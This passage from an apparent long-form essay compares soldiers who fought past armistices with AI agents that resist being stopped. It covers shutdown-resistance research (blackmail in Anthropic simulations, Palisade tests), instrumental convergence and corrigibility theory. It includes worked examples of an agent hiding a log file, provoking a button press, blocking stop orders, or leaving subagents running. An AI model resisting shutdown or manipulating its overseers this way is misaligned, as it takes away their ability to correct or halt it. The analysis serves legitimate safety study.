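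Punishment might matter more to an agent that had internal states it acted to end. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) looked for this by injecting a "pain" state into language models and offering them two buttons, one that relieved the pain and one that did nothing. In some versions, relief also deleted the user's files, or the user's poems and photographs of their children. Its main finding was that the models do not report the injected states. McRae (2026), in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*, describes research in which a handful of models did choose relief even when this harmed the user. Choosing a button labelled as pain relief is weak evidence of pain, since a model could do it by following the story in the prompt. Deterrence would also require the agent to foresee the state and change its behaviour to avoid it.

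None of these tests threatened an agent to make it obey an order to stop. The most obvious threat, shutdown, would be useless when the order is to shut down, because obeying brings the same result as the punishment. The threat could also provoke the agent. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) describes simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which nearly every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail or corporate espionage when faced with shutdown or replacement.

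### When stopping is what ends you

A soldier's wish to live counts in favour of obeying a ceasefire, whereas S, the weight an agent's behaviour gives to its own continued operation, counts against obeying a shutdown order. For example, an agent with a nearly finished repair, where pG is 45 and deference is 50, obeys an order to stop. If S is 20 and ignoring a shutdown order would keep the agent running, carrying on is worth 65, and a deference of 50 is no longer enough to make it obey. A soldier has no equivalent of S to add to the value of carrying on, because fighting on is the dangerous choice for him. An agent may "want" to stay in operation only to finish its task, in which case pG already covers that motive and S is zero.

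The reversal is much weaker when the operator halts one task and leaves the agent running. The agent keeps its S whether or not it obeys, so S does not affect the comparison. If one halt in ten led to a shutdown that the agent could have avoided by continuing to work, S would count for only 2 units, and the agent would still stop. S could even give the agent a reason to obey, much as a soldier has, because the operator may well kill the process from outside if the agent ignores a halt.

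TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that in tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. This hints that finality matters, but the tests compared two kinds of shutdown, so they don't show how the same models would respond to a halt.

### Whether shutdown resembles death

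The psychologist and neuroscientist Peter J. Marshall disputes the comparison with living things in an essay for The Conversation, which the Romanian news site Digi24 summarises. He is responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that survival is the first thing practically any developing entity learns. Marshall points out that natural selection works over generations, favouring rabbits that run from foxes without giving any individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive.

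Marshall's main argument is that an organism stays alive by continually maintaining and rebuilding itself. A rabbit is always digesting, regulating its temperature and repairing its tissues, and this work builds the structures that make the work possible. For example, the lining of its gut absorbs food, and the rabbit uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. For the rabbit, being alive consists of this activity, and death is its irreversible end. An AI system, by contrast, runs on equipment that people maintain. A model that prevents its own shutdown in a safety test continues its task but doesn't start maintaining itself. Marshall concludes that a model does not stay alive by remaining switched on or die when it is switched off.

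An operator can keep a copy of an AI model's parameters and start the model again, which nobody can do for a dead animal. Shutting down one running agent may erase its working notes and task history, but if the operator has saved these too, the interruption need not destroy anything. An order never to run the model again is closer to death in one respect, because it is meant to be irreversible.

But Marshall's argument is about what shutdown is, while S measures only how the agent behaves. A model that has learned from human writing might respond to the word "shutdown" as characters in stories respond to death, just as models seem to give in to pointless threats. It might resist even though it would be wrong about its situation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about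 language models. That is a good reason to doubt the stories, but models have also been trained on them.

### Arkin's robot that can hold its fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a battlefield robot with nothing to fear would be more restrained, because it does not need to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could kill him, while a robot can wait or move closer for a better look, since the army would lose a machine if it were wrong.

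A soldier at a checkpoint might see a car approaching without slowing. If he thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the driver will kill him, and he values his own life at 10,000, waiting carries an expected loss of 200. He fires if he puts the harm of probably killing an innocent driver at 150. For a robot that would cost 500 to replace, on the same scale, the expected loss from waiting is only 10, so it holds its fire.

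Suppose the soldier and the robot are attacking a village and are ordered to stop. As before, carrying on brings a one-in-fifty risk of destruction, and what remains to be won is worth 45. For the soldier, that risk is an expected loss of 200, so he stops, whatever he thinks of his officers. For the robot, the expected loss is only 10, so it carries on unless deference adds at least 35. The robot's lack of fear, which spared the driver, here removes a reason to stop attacking.

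This does not undermine Arkin's case, because he was writing about the decision to open fire and never relied on fear to make a robot obey. He proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the control software that blocks the use of force when it would break the laws of war or the robot's rules of engagement. A designer could treat an order to stop in the same way, as a limit that no expected gain can outweigh. The robot would then stop because someone had built that limit and it worked, not because the robot lacked fear. An army may also tell an expensive robot to protect itself, or to protect the soldiers beside it, and either instruction would bring back some of the pressure to shoot early.

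Giving the robot an artificial fear of destruction would be a poor way to make it stop. If it valued its own survival at 10,000, it would break off the attack as readily as the soldier does. But it would also fire on the car, and it would have a strong reason to resist anyone who came to switch it off permanently.

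## Soldiers who did not want to stop

Soldiers do not always welcome an end to fighting, although one who values his own life highly ought to be glad of any reason to break off an attack. American infantry advanced at 9:30 on the last morning of the First World War, and some of the generals who sent them were sorry to see the war end. Japanese officers tried to block their emperor's surrender in 1945, and an American division destroyed a retreating Iraqi column two days into a ceasefire.

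### The last morning of the First World War

The German delegates signed the armistice at about ten past five, and it took effect at eleven. According to the historian Joseph Persico, in an article republished by HistoryNet, the American commander, General John Pershing, told his armies in the interim that the armistice had been signed and when it would begin, but not what to do until then. Marshal Foch's order of 9 November to keep up the pressure on the retreating Germans still stood. An attack at ten o'clock therefore broke no order, so what soldiers did that morning is better evidence of whether they wanted to stop than of whether they would obey an order to stop.

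Some commanders held their men back, while others kept attacking. When a brigadier asked to attack to straighten out a dent in his front, Major General William Haan of the 32nd Division refused to risk lives for a neater line on the map. Major General William Wright of the 89th sent a brigade to take the town of Stenay, partly because his men had gone a long time without proper baths and Stenay probably had some. His division took 365 casualties in the final hours, including 61 dead. In the 81st Division, one regimental commander told his men to take cover, but a superior overruled him forty minutes before the armistice. Brigadier General William Nicholson heard of the armistice sixteen minutes before it began and ordered no let-up until eleven.

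Some of these men had aims that the armistice did not meet. Pershing wanted Germany's unconditional surrender and thought a milder ending would lead to another war. Foch had seen much of France devastated, and Persico told PBS's *Bloody Resolution to WWI Remembered on Veteran's Day* (2004) that one motive for the attacks was to punish the Germans. The French general Charles Mangin burst into tears at the news, according to Forces War Records, because he wanted the Allies to sign in the heart of Germany, where nobody could deny the defeat. An Allied private had little left to gain by eleven o'clock, but G was still large for these generals because they wanted the Germans to be beaten and to know it.

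A more ordinary military reason to keep fighting was that the armistice might fail. The Australian War Memorial notes that some units fought for ground until the last minute to hold the best position if it did. That was prudent, because an armistice only suspends a war. But Pershing's chief of operations, Brigadier General Fox Conner, later conceded that an order to stop as early as possible would not have endangered American forces.

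Ambition was also a factor. Brigadier General John Sherburne, an artillery commander who had since returned to civilian life, testified that the army judged its divisions by the ground they gained, which he called a false standard of excellence. After eleven, a division could no longer improve its standing by that measure. He compared the officers to a child who knows that someone will soon take his toy away and wants to use it as much as he can before then. He also admitted that he himself would have given in to pressure from headquarters, since he "would far rather have been killed" than demoted.

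Enlisted men mostly saw things differently. Sherburne's troops were overjoyed around midnight when German rockets and flares lit up the sky. He could not recall any of his units celebrating the next day, after an attack that they all thought was a needless waste. The historian of the 33rd Division wrote that the men considered the losses "useless and little short of murder".

Unlike the rest, Private Henry Gunther of the 313th Infantry attacked in the last minute before the armistice. The army had demoted him from sergeant after a censor read a letter in which he advised a friend to stay out of the war, and a man who had been his equal now commanded him. At 10:59, while his company lay in front of two German machine guns that had stopped firing, he got up and ran at them. His sergeant shouted at him to stop and the Germans waved him back before killing him with a burst of five rounds. He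 may have wanted to restore his reputation before the war ended, but he told nobody why he charged.

Artillerymen could keep firing at much less risk. The Australian War Memorial describes American batteries that used up their ammunition and competed to fire last. On the British front, a machine-gunner fired a whole belt at two minutes to eleven, stood up, took off his helmet, bowed and walked to the rear. Such gestures achieved little and carried almost no risk for the men who made them, but they endangered the people they fired at.

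### Where the figure of 2,738 dead comes from

Accounts of the morning often say that 2,738 men died. The Press and Journal, for instance, gives the number without a source. *The horrible, absurd end of the war to end all wars* (Rodricks, 2021) traces both this number and an estimate of 10,944 casualties on all sides to Persico's book about the last day, *Eleventh Month, Eleventh Day, Eleventh Hour* (2004). Casualties include the wounded and missing, but writers sometimes treat them all as deaths. In 2018 the Guardian said that about 11,000 soldiers were killed that day and had to correct it, according to *Last day casualties*, a Great War Forum post by tootrock (2018).

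In another thread there, *Last casualties November 11th 1918*, Phil Andrade suspects that Persico simply assumed one casualty in four was fatal. A quarter of 10,944 is 2,736, which makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

Persico's figures for the separate armies make the total of 2,738 deaths look too high. He estimates American losses at 320 killed and more than 3,240 seriously wounded, so about one casualty in eleven died. The US Army reported 268 killed and 2,769 seriously wounded, but its count left out divisions serving with the British and French and listed no deaths in the 28th Division, where one brigade alone reported 191 killed and wounded. British Empire losses came to about 2,400, but forum members who searched war graves records found only about 300 deaths in France and Belgium that day, including men who died of older wounds.

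If the figure of 2,738 deaths is right, roughly 2,100 of the dead must have been French or German. Persico gives those two armies about 5,300 casualties, so about 40% of them would have to be deaths. If the share who died was the same as among American casualties, the total for all armies would be nearer 1,000. Then the claim, which Rodricks repeats, that more men died that morning than on an average day of the war would be false, because Persico's average for the Western Front is 2,250 deaths a day.

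### The inquiry in Congress

Families wrote to Congress to ask why their sons had died, and the House of Representatives gave the question to a subcommittee that was already looking into the army's spending overseas. Its chairman, Royal Johnson, had served in Gunther's regiment. Its counsel, Samuel Ansell, got all the senior American commanders on the Western Front to state in writing when they had heard of the signing, whether their men had kept fighting afterward, why, and with what losses.

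Conner had the hardest time as a witness. Oscar Bland, a Republican member, asked him how many generals the army had lost on 11 November. Conner said none, a figure nobody disputed, and he did not know how many colonels had died. Bland said he was convinced that no officer of very high rank had risked his life that day. Conner called the charge exceedingly unjust. It doesn't hold for the British army, in which a bullet hit Brigadier Bernard Freyberg's saddle that morning as he led cavalry on a ten-mile dash to save a bridge at Lessines.

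Ansell argued that Foch's and Pershing's orders together left a division commander no authority to stop early. Lieutenant General Hunter Liggett, who had commanded the First Army, said he would not have stopped in such a commander's place. Haan had held back anyway, and Persico mentions no reprimand.

Johnson concluded in his draft report that there had been "needless slaughter". Henry Flood of Virginia, the subcommittee's only Democrat, replied that the report defamed the victorious commanders, and that the Republicans were looking for something to criticise in a war fought under a Democratic president. After three hours of argument in the full committee, Johnson struck the charge from his draft on 3 March 1920, and Congress held nobody responsible.

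### Tokyo and Lubang in 1945

On the night of 14 August 1945, about a dozen Japanese army officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to stop the broadcast in which Emperor Hirohito would announce Japan's surrender. According to The Japan Times' *Generals foiled Aug. 15 palace coup* (2005), nearly 1,000 soldiers occupied the grounds of the Imperial Palace for six hours while the plotters looked for two records of the emperor reading the surrender decree. The plotters feared that surrender would destroy the imperial system. They hoped that if they held the palace, the rest of the army would join them and fight on for better terms.

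The revolt had less support than the number of soldiers suggests. When the commander of the Imperial Guards division refused to take part, the conspirators killed him and issued a forged order in his name. Most of the men in the palace grounds probably thought they were obeying him, and Hatanaka was exploiting that obedience. The revolt collapsed when General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in eastern Japan, arrived and told the officers there that the order was false. Time adds that no general or admiral had joined the plot. Even Admiral Takijiro Onishi, the most passionate advocate of fighting to the end, had given up. Hatanaka killed himself shortly before the broadcast, and most of Japan's forces then obeyed the emperor and laid down their arms.

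Some soldiers never accepted that the order to surrender was real. Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 to fight as a guerrilla. His superiors forbade him to kill himself and promised to come back for him, however long it took. In his memoir *No Surrender* (1974), he describes finding leaflets that said the war was over, including one with a surrender order from a Japanese general. He and his three companions studied the wording and decided it was an American trick. Later search parties brought newspapers and family photographs, and he explained those away too.

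Onoda held out for 29 years. One companion left and surrendered, and two died in gunfights with local forces or police. Onoda's group killed about 30 islanders. In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and asked him to come home. Onoda said he would need an order from his superior. Suzuki returned the next month with Yoshimi Taniguchi, a former major who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi read the order aloud, and Onoda stopped fighting that day.

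His case shows how much a soldier's response to an order can depend on whether he believes it is genuine. Training had taught him to expect forgeries, so he took each new leaflet as confirmation that the enemy was still trying to trick him. He kept fighting through great hardship while he waited for the one order he would obey, which makes him a much better example of deference than of a man who fought because fighting was easy.

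As the years passed, Onoda also had more to lose by believing the leaflets. In 1946 he would have had to accept that a few months of hardship had been pointless, but by 1974 he also had to accept that two friends had died for nothing. Onoda recalls that when Taniguchi finished reading, he felt like a fool and asked himself what he had been doing all that time.

### Rumaila, March 1991

The American-led coalition that drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War halted its attack at eight in the morning on 28 February 1991. Two days later, on 2 March, the US 24th Infantry Division destroyed much of an Iraqi armoured column near the Rumaila oilfield, west of Basra. The Los Angeles Times' *One of the Biggest Gulf Battles Came After Cease-Fire* covers the testimony that the division's commander, Major General Barry McCaffrey, gave to a Senate committee. He said that the Iraqis were retreating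 towards Baghdad when they blundered into his positions before dawn, and that some of them fired rocket-propelled grenades and a tank gun. He responded with an infantry brigade, three tank task forces, five artillery battalions and a battalion of Apache attack helicopters.

McCaffrey counted at least 630 destroyed Iraqi vehicles and weapons, including trucks. Jamieson's official Air Force history lists 346 armoured vehicles, including 30 T-72 tanks. McCaffrey reported one American death and gave no number for Iraqi deaths. He said the actual fighting lasted 15 to 30 minutes and that most of the enemy fled on foot.

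The ceasefire allowed field commanders to protect their troops from enemy threats, so McCaffrey could say he had complied with it. The journalist Seymour Hersh disputed this in The New Yorker in 2000. According to Salon (2000), Hersh described a one-sided attack by a division that had seen very little sustained action, under a general who felt he had not done enough damage. McCaffrey answered that Hersh was second-guessing him from an armchair ten years later, while his division had faced the fourth-largest army in the world. Army investigations found no wrongdoing.

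Both accounts could be partly true. Some Iraqis may well have fired, and a commander who thought his work unfinished would be quicker to see that as a threat. An exception for self-defence leaves the decision to fire with someone who may want to keep fighting. The battle ended because there was little left nearby to destroy. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, brought up the battle at the ceasefire talks the next day, when he proposed a permanent line between the armies.

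### Revenge, wasted losses and forward panic

For a soldier who wants revenge, fighting has a value of its own, even after the outcome is settled. If he wants to hurt the enemy, p is close to 1 as long as an enemy is within range, and an armistice takes away his chance without giving him anything in return. The British high command had a milder version of this motive in 1918. It had retreated from Mons in the first month of the war and, by Persico's account, wanted to end the war by retaking the city. British Empire forces did so, but few of the men killed or wounded in the attack would have chosen to make that sacrifice.

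Past losses can raise G in a similar way, because people often feel that stopping would make a sacrifice meaningless. Strictly, the dead should not count, since they stay dead whatever anyone does next. Suppose a soldier would again gain 50 units by taking a village, with a nine-in-ten chance of success, and the risk to his life comes to 100. Carrying on is worth only 45, so he stops. If he has lost friends there and adds another 100 to the value of winning so that they did not die in vain, carrying on is worth 135, and he attacks. The deaths have worn him down, but they have also made the village worth more to him. This effect depends on a real chance of winning. If p falls to one in ten, carrying on is worth only 15, and he stops.

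The psychologist Barry Staw found a similar pattern among business students. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had them divide research money between parts of a company and then told some of them that their choice was doing badly. Students who had made the original choice themselves put more new money into the failing part than students who had inherited that choice. This suggests that generals, who order the attacks, might find it harder to write off the losses than the men who only carry them out, though a classroom exercise with imaginary money is weak support for that.

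Anger and momentum can also stop men from weighing up what they are doing. The sociologist Randall Collins calls an extreme form of this "forward panic". In his theory, most people who face an opponent are so tense and frightened that they fight badly or hardly at all. *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence* (Collins, 2009) describes how one side's tension turns into a rush when a long confrontation or chase ends with the other side suddenly falling down or retreating in confusion. The attackers pile on, do far more violence than they need to, and for a while are "unable to stop" hitting or firing. This can last minutes or hours. If the retreating enemy has got away, the attackers may kill civilians instead.

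Collins told the University of Pennsylvania's magazine Omnia that he chose the word "panic" because it implies a compulsion that overwhelms higher brain function. A soldier overwhelmed in this way would hardly take in an order to stop, so the order would fail however much he respected the officer who gave it. The German machine-gunner who pushed his comrade's body off the ammunition belt and went on firing may have been in such a state. Collins thinks that training can teach soldiers and police to guard against it. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Violence* draws a similar lesson for officers, who could learn to recognise the situations in which panic is likely.

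Collins's evidence is mostly photographs, video recordings and interviews, and *Shedding light on the dark zone*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubts that such material can reveal what people feel during violence. His theory also fits Rumaila less well than it first seems. The tense wait in the dark and the weak, retreating enemy match his description, but organising an attack that combined tanks, artillery and helicopters required calm. Collins treats long-range weapons separately, because gunners who never face their opponents escape most of the fear. This helps explain how artillery crews could compete to fire last in 1918 without needing to be in a frenzy.

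### Pilots close to the runway

Aviation researchers also study reluctance to stop. They use the term "plan continuation" for a crew sticking to its original plan when conditions have changed enough to call for another one. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared the tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth with weather radar. Pilots were more likely to fly into a thunderstorm if they were close to the airport, if they were running late, if it was dark or if another aircraft had just gone ahead of them.

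Airlines have a standing order that crews must break off a landing and go around for another attempt if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up near the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches.

Pilots face no enemy here and have no wish for revenge. They are often tired, which gives them a reason to land. They also share their passengers' danger. In terms of the inequality, p rises towards 1 near the runway and very little effort remains, while going around takes more time and fuel. A coding agent that declines to stop because its repair is nearly finished gives the same kind of reason.

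Pilots may also continue for reasons other than the pull of a near goal. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so crews may have learned from experience that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. A go-around also has hazards. A pilot near the airport has less room to steer around a storm than one who is fifty miles away, so the Dallas pilots may have continued partly because they had fewer alternatives.

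### How often troops fight on

In most of these cases, the people who wanted to continue had an aim they had not yet achieved, and most of the danger would fall on others. The American generals of 1918 and the gunners fit this pattern well. The Tokyo plotters fit it in part. They risked their own lives in the revolt, but the longer war they wanted would have killed far more people. Gunther, Onoda and the pilots do not fit, although an approach that usually ends safely may not feel very dangerous to the pilots.

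Historians remember these episodes because they were unusual or shocking, so the episodes can't show how often soldiers resist an order to stop. Data on ceasefires are more systematic. *Introducing the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) lists 2,202 ceasefires in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. In *Peace Time* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer where the agreement included measures such as demilitarised zones. One would expect this if soldiers fear that only their side will stop.

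But a ceasefire can break down because a government orders a new attack, in which case the soldiers who carry it out are obeying orders. Counts of individual violations have the same problem. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recorded more than 400,000 in eastern Ukraine in 2017, mostly explosions and bursts of fire. We can't tell from such a count whether a gunner ignored his orders or followed them, and it leaves out every unit that was ordered to stop firing and did.

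A better measure would be how many of the units that received an order to stop went on firing. Ansell's questionnaire came close, because it also asked commanders whether any of their men had fought on after eleven. Persico's article mentions no one who did. Forces War Records does describe a German lieutenant named Thoma, who walked over to the American lines after eleven to greet the men there as friends. They shot him because nobody had yet told them the war was over.

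## Why an unfinished task is a reason to avoid being stopped

An AI agent with a half-finished task is like the generals who attacked on the last morning of the First World War. It has something left to achieve and faces little risk from carrying on. Several computer scientists and philosophers argue that the unfinished task alone gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped. They say this holds for almost any task, even if the agent does not care about its own survival.

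### Chess, coffee and staying switched on

At a workshop in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could do harm. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), explains that a robot plays no more chess once somebody has turned it off. If it picks the actions that lead to the most chess, it will pick ones that keep it running. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the argument for people who still disputed it.

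The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. His workshop slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), include the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Another set of slides, on the website of the Austrian university TU Wien, presents the argument as a syllogism: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and so it must disable its off-switch.

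The argument assumes an agent that has a goal and chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal. If someone stops the agent, it can do nothing more, so the goal is less likely to be achieved. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped. This reasoning doesn't depend on pain, fear or a wish to live, so it would hold even if Marshall is right that a machine has no life to lose.

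*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) bases its argument on power being useful for pursuing objectives, which doesn't require AI systems to resemble humans. This is its reply to people who object that humans seek power only because evolution favoured those who did, and that AI systems will have no such history. The same reply works for staying switched on. The paper takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Evolution was not trying to prevent power-seeking, while developers can try, and they may find it isn't very hard.

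The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is his first example. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

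Bostrom's argument applies only if the agent's final goal extends some way into the future and the agent can help achieve it by continuing to exist. Popular versions often omit these conditions. He also notes that software can make exact copies of itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect one copy if others will pursue the same goal.

In the simplest case of the inequality, the running cost, danger, punishment and weight on the agent's own survival are all zero. An agent with a 90% chance of finishing a repair worth 1 then carries on unless its deference, O, exceeds 0.9. If O is fixed at 5, an order would easily stop this agent, but it would not stop one with the same chance of finishing a task worth 10. A fixed level of deference that is enough to stop an agent on small tasks could therefore be too low on important ones.

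The bare case also assumes that the repair never gets done if the agent stops. If a colleague or another copy of the agent would finish it with a probability of 0.85, carrying on raises the chance of success only from 0.85 to 0.9, and even slight deference is enough to make the agent stop. If the operator will probably kill the process before the repair is finished, p might fall to 0.1, and simply ignoring the order achieves very little. To get p back to 0.9, the agent would have to interfere with the operator's means of stopping it, which is a much more serious kind of non-compliance.

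### One reward function in ten

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states and actions. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads, sometimes randomly, to another state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats under that reward function.

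Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there for good. The agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, so the rewards it collects on the way don't matter and it heads for the end state with the highest reward. If we draw the ten rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for nine reward functions in ten. This follows from the number of alternatives to shutdown, without any assumption that shutdown is bad.

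The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any ten different rewards can be assigned to the ten end states in 3,628,800 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them. If a designer chooses rewards that make shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of the other nine end states gives an assignment that doesn't, so there are nine such alternatives. In the general result, "most" refers to a similar count over all the rearrangements of a reward function.

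Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state can expect 0.5, because it has to take whatever reward that state has. An agent that can still choose among nine end states can expect 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws. The paper illustrates this with a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left would get the player killed by a ghost. That move leads only to the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most of them are nothing like Pac-Man's actual scoring.

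The result about shutdown requires a finite number of states, an optimal policy and an agent that maximises average reward. Shutdown must be a state that the agent can never leave, and there must be at least two other states in which it could remain. The agent's patience also matters a great deal. Suppose the agent in the example must either shut down at once or enter a corridor that leads to the other nine states. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares shutdown with the corridor alone, so shutdown is best for half of all reward functions instead of a tenth.

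The one-in-ten figure comes from shuffling rewards, which is not how developers choose them, so it does not predict that nine in ten trained agents will resist. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Their model also contains no order to stop, and so nothing corresponding to O, because shutdown is simply one of the states the agent can end up in. To represent an agent at work, the states would have to record whether someone had told it to stop. A reward function could then favour stopping only in the states where someone had.

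*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection, which it calls "motivational inertness", that knowing what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour tells us little about how that agent will behave. This seems right when we know something about the agent's training. Counting rearrangements is more useful when we know almost nothing about the agent's goal, because then we have no reason to expect that goal to be an exception.

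### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) concerns any procedure whose choice depends on a setting, such as a goal, that someone can change. In one example, the procedure takes a number from one to six and chooses A if the number is one and B otherwise. It isn't maximising anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from A to B if changing the setting can switch its choice in this way. They show that such procedures tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, and an agent that stays in operation usually has more outcomes open to it than one that doesn't.

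The paper also describes a "stubborn" procedure, which isn't retargetable because it chooses A whatever its setting. An agent that obeyed a genuine order to stop, whatever its task, would be stubborn in this sense, and the theorem would not apply to it. So the theorem doesn't settle the most important question for coding agents, whether changing their task changes how they respond to an order.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to trained agents. An agent encounters only some situations in training, so many different goals, which they call training-compatible, would produce the same good behaviour in all of them. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals, and place it in a new situation where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. For any compatible goal that favours shutdown,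 they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. The new goal fits the training just as well, because training included neither state, but a sufficiently patient agent with this goal avoids shutdown. If all the compatible goals are equally likely, the agent chooses shutdown at most half the time, and less often as the number of states to which it can keep returning grows.

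The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this "if" is the weak point. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or scare children with it, but having many such options doesn't make them less likely to walk away. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about albino snakes. Thorstad argues that current models similarly learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop in one setting may well do so in another. He accepts that training may include too few such requests, and that adding more would make agents safer. The theorem is not evidence either way on whether training includes too few.

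Thorstad also disputes the assumption that an agent has a single goal. A model may have been trained to finish tasks, follow instructions, respect what people want and avoid harm. Staying in operation can help with one of these goals and conflict with another, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how it weighs them. Language models are even harder to predict, because the same model can behave as if it had quite different goals when the prompt changes.

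*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply for much more capable systems. It argues that they will probably develop broad goals that their developers did not intend, and that training could reinforce these goals, because a system might behave well in order to earn reward. This prediction about future systems may be wrong, but a much weaker assumption is enough when an agent is ordered to stop fixing a bug. The argument applies if the agent behaves, for that one run, as if finishing mattered, even if it has other aims or behaves differently tomorrow.

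### Paying an agent to stop

If an agent resists being stopped because it values finishing its task more, its designers could try to make it value stopping too. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) showed in *Corrigibility* why this is difficult. They wanted an agent that shuts down when its programmers press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise does its job.

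The model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives its normal payoff for the job. If they do, it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down and a lower one for anything else, so it always obeys once the button has been pressed. The problem is with its first action, which it chooses while it can still influence whether anyone presses the button.

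Take a job worth 10 and a button that the programmers will press with a probability of 0.5 if the agent behaves normally. The agent could also hide a worrying log file. That would take effort and lower the value of the job to 9, but it would cut the probability of a press to 0.1. If s is the payoff for shutting down, the expected values are

normal behaviour: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5s = 5 + 0.5s

hiding the file: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1s = 8.1 + 0.1s

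Hiding the file is better whenever s is below 7.75. Suppose the agent could instead do something alarming, which would also lower the value of the job to 9 but raise the probability of a press to 0.9. This is worth 0.9 + 0.9s, which beats normal behaviour whenever s is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent has a reason to spend effort preventing the press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and causing it if the payoff is too high. They warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

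Here any s between 7.75 and 10.25 would be safe. This range exists only because manipulation takes effort. If hiding the file or causing alarm took none, s would have to be exactly 10, the value of the job. The numbers also differ from one job to the next. Suppose a developer gives full marks both for a successful repair and for obeying an order to stop. An agent facing a hard bug may have only a three-in-ten chance of repairing it, so if it pursues the score, it would do better to have someone stop it.

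None of this shows that such an agent would provoke a stop. It might have no way to do so, or its training might never have rewarded doing so. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building agents whose goal is to shut down, and argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious because an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it.

The model also distinguishes a tendency to disobey orders from a tendency to prevent them from arriving, which the inequality does not. An agent can obey every order it receives and still have a reason to prevent an order to stop from reaching it, just as an officer who would never disobey a ceasefire might prefer to leave the field telephone unanswered. A test that gives the agent an order to stop and checks whether it obeys would miss this behaviour.

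*Human Control* (2023) also distinguishes an agent's decision to obey a shutdown order from the shutdown itself, which it counts as complete only if any subagents have shut down too. For example, a coding agent could stop its own work as ordered while a second agent it had launched went on editing files.

Soares and colleagues also don't favor adding penalties for manipulation, because an agent that would gain from misleading its programmers still has a reason to look for a way the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather have an agent with nothing to gain from the deception.

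### Thornley's three theorems

The difficulty might come from the particular payoffs that Soares and colleagues chose, so Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, starts from more general assumptions about preferences. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens once the button has or hasn't been pressed.

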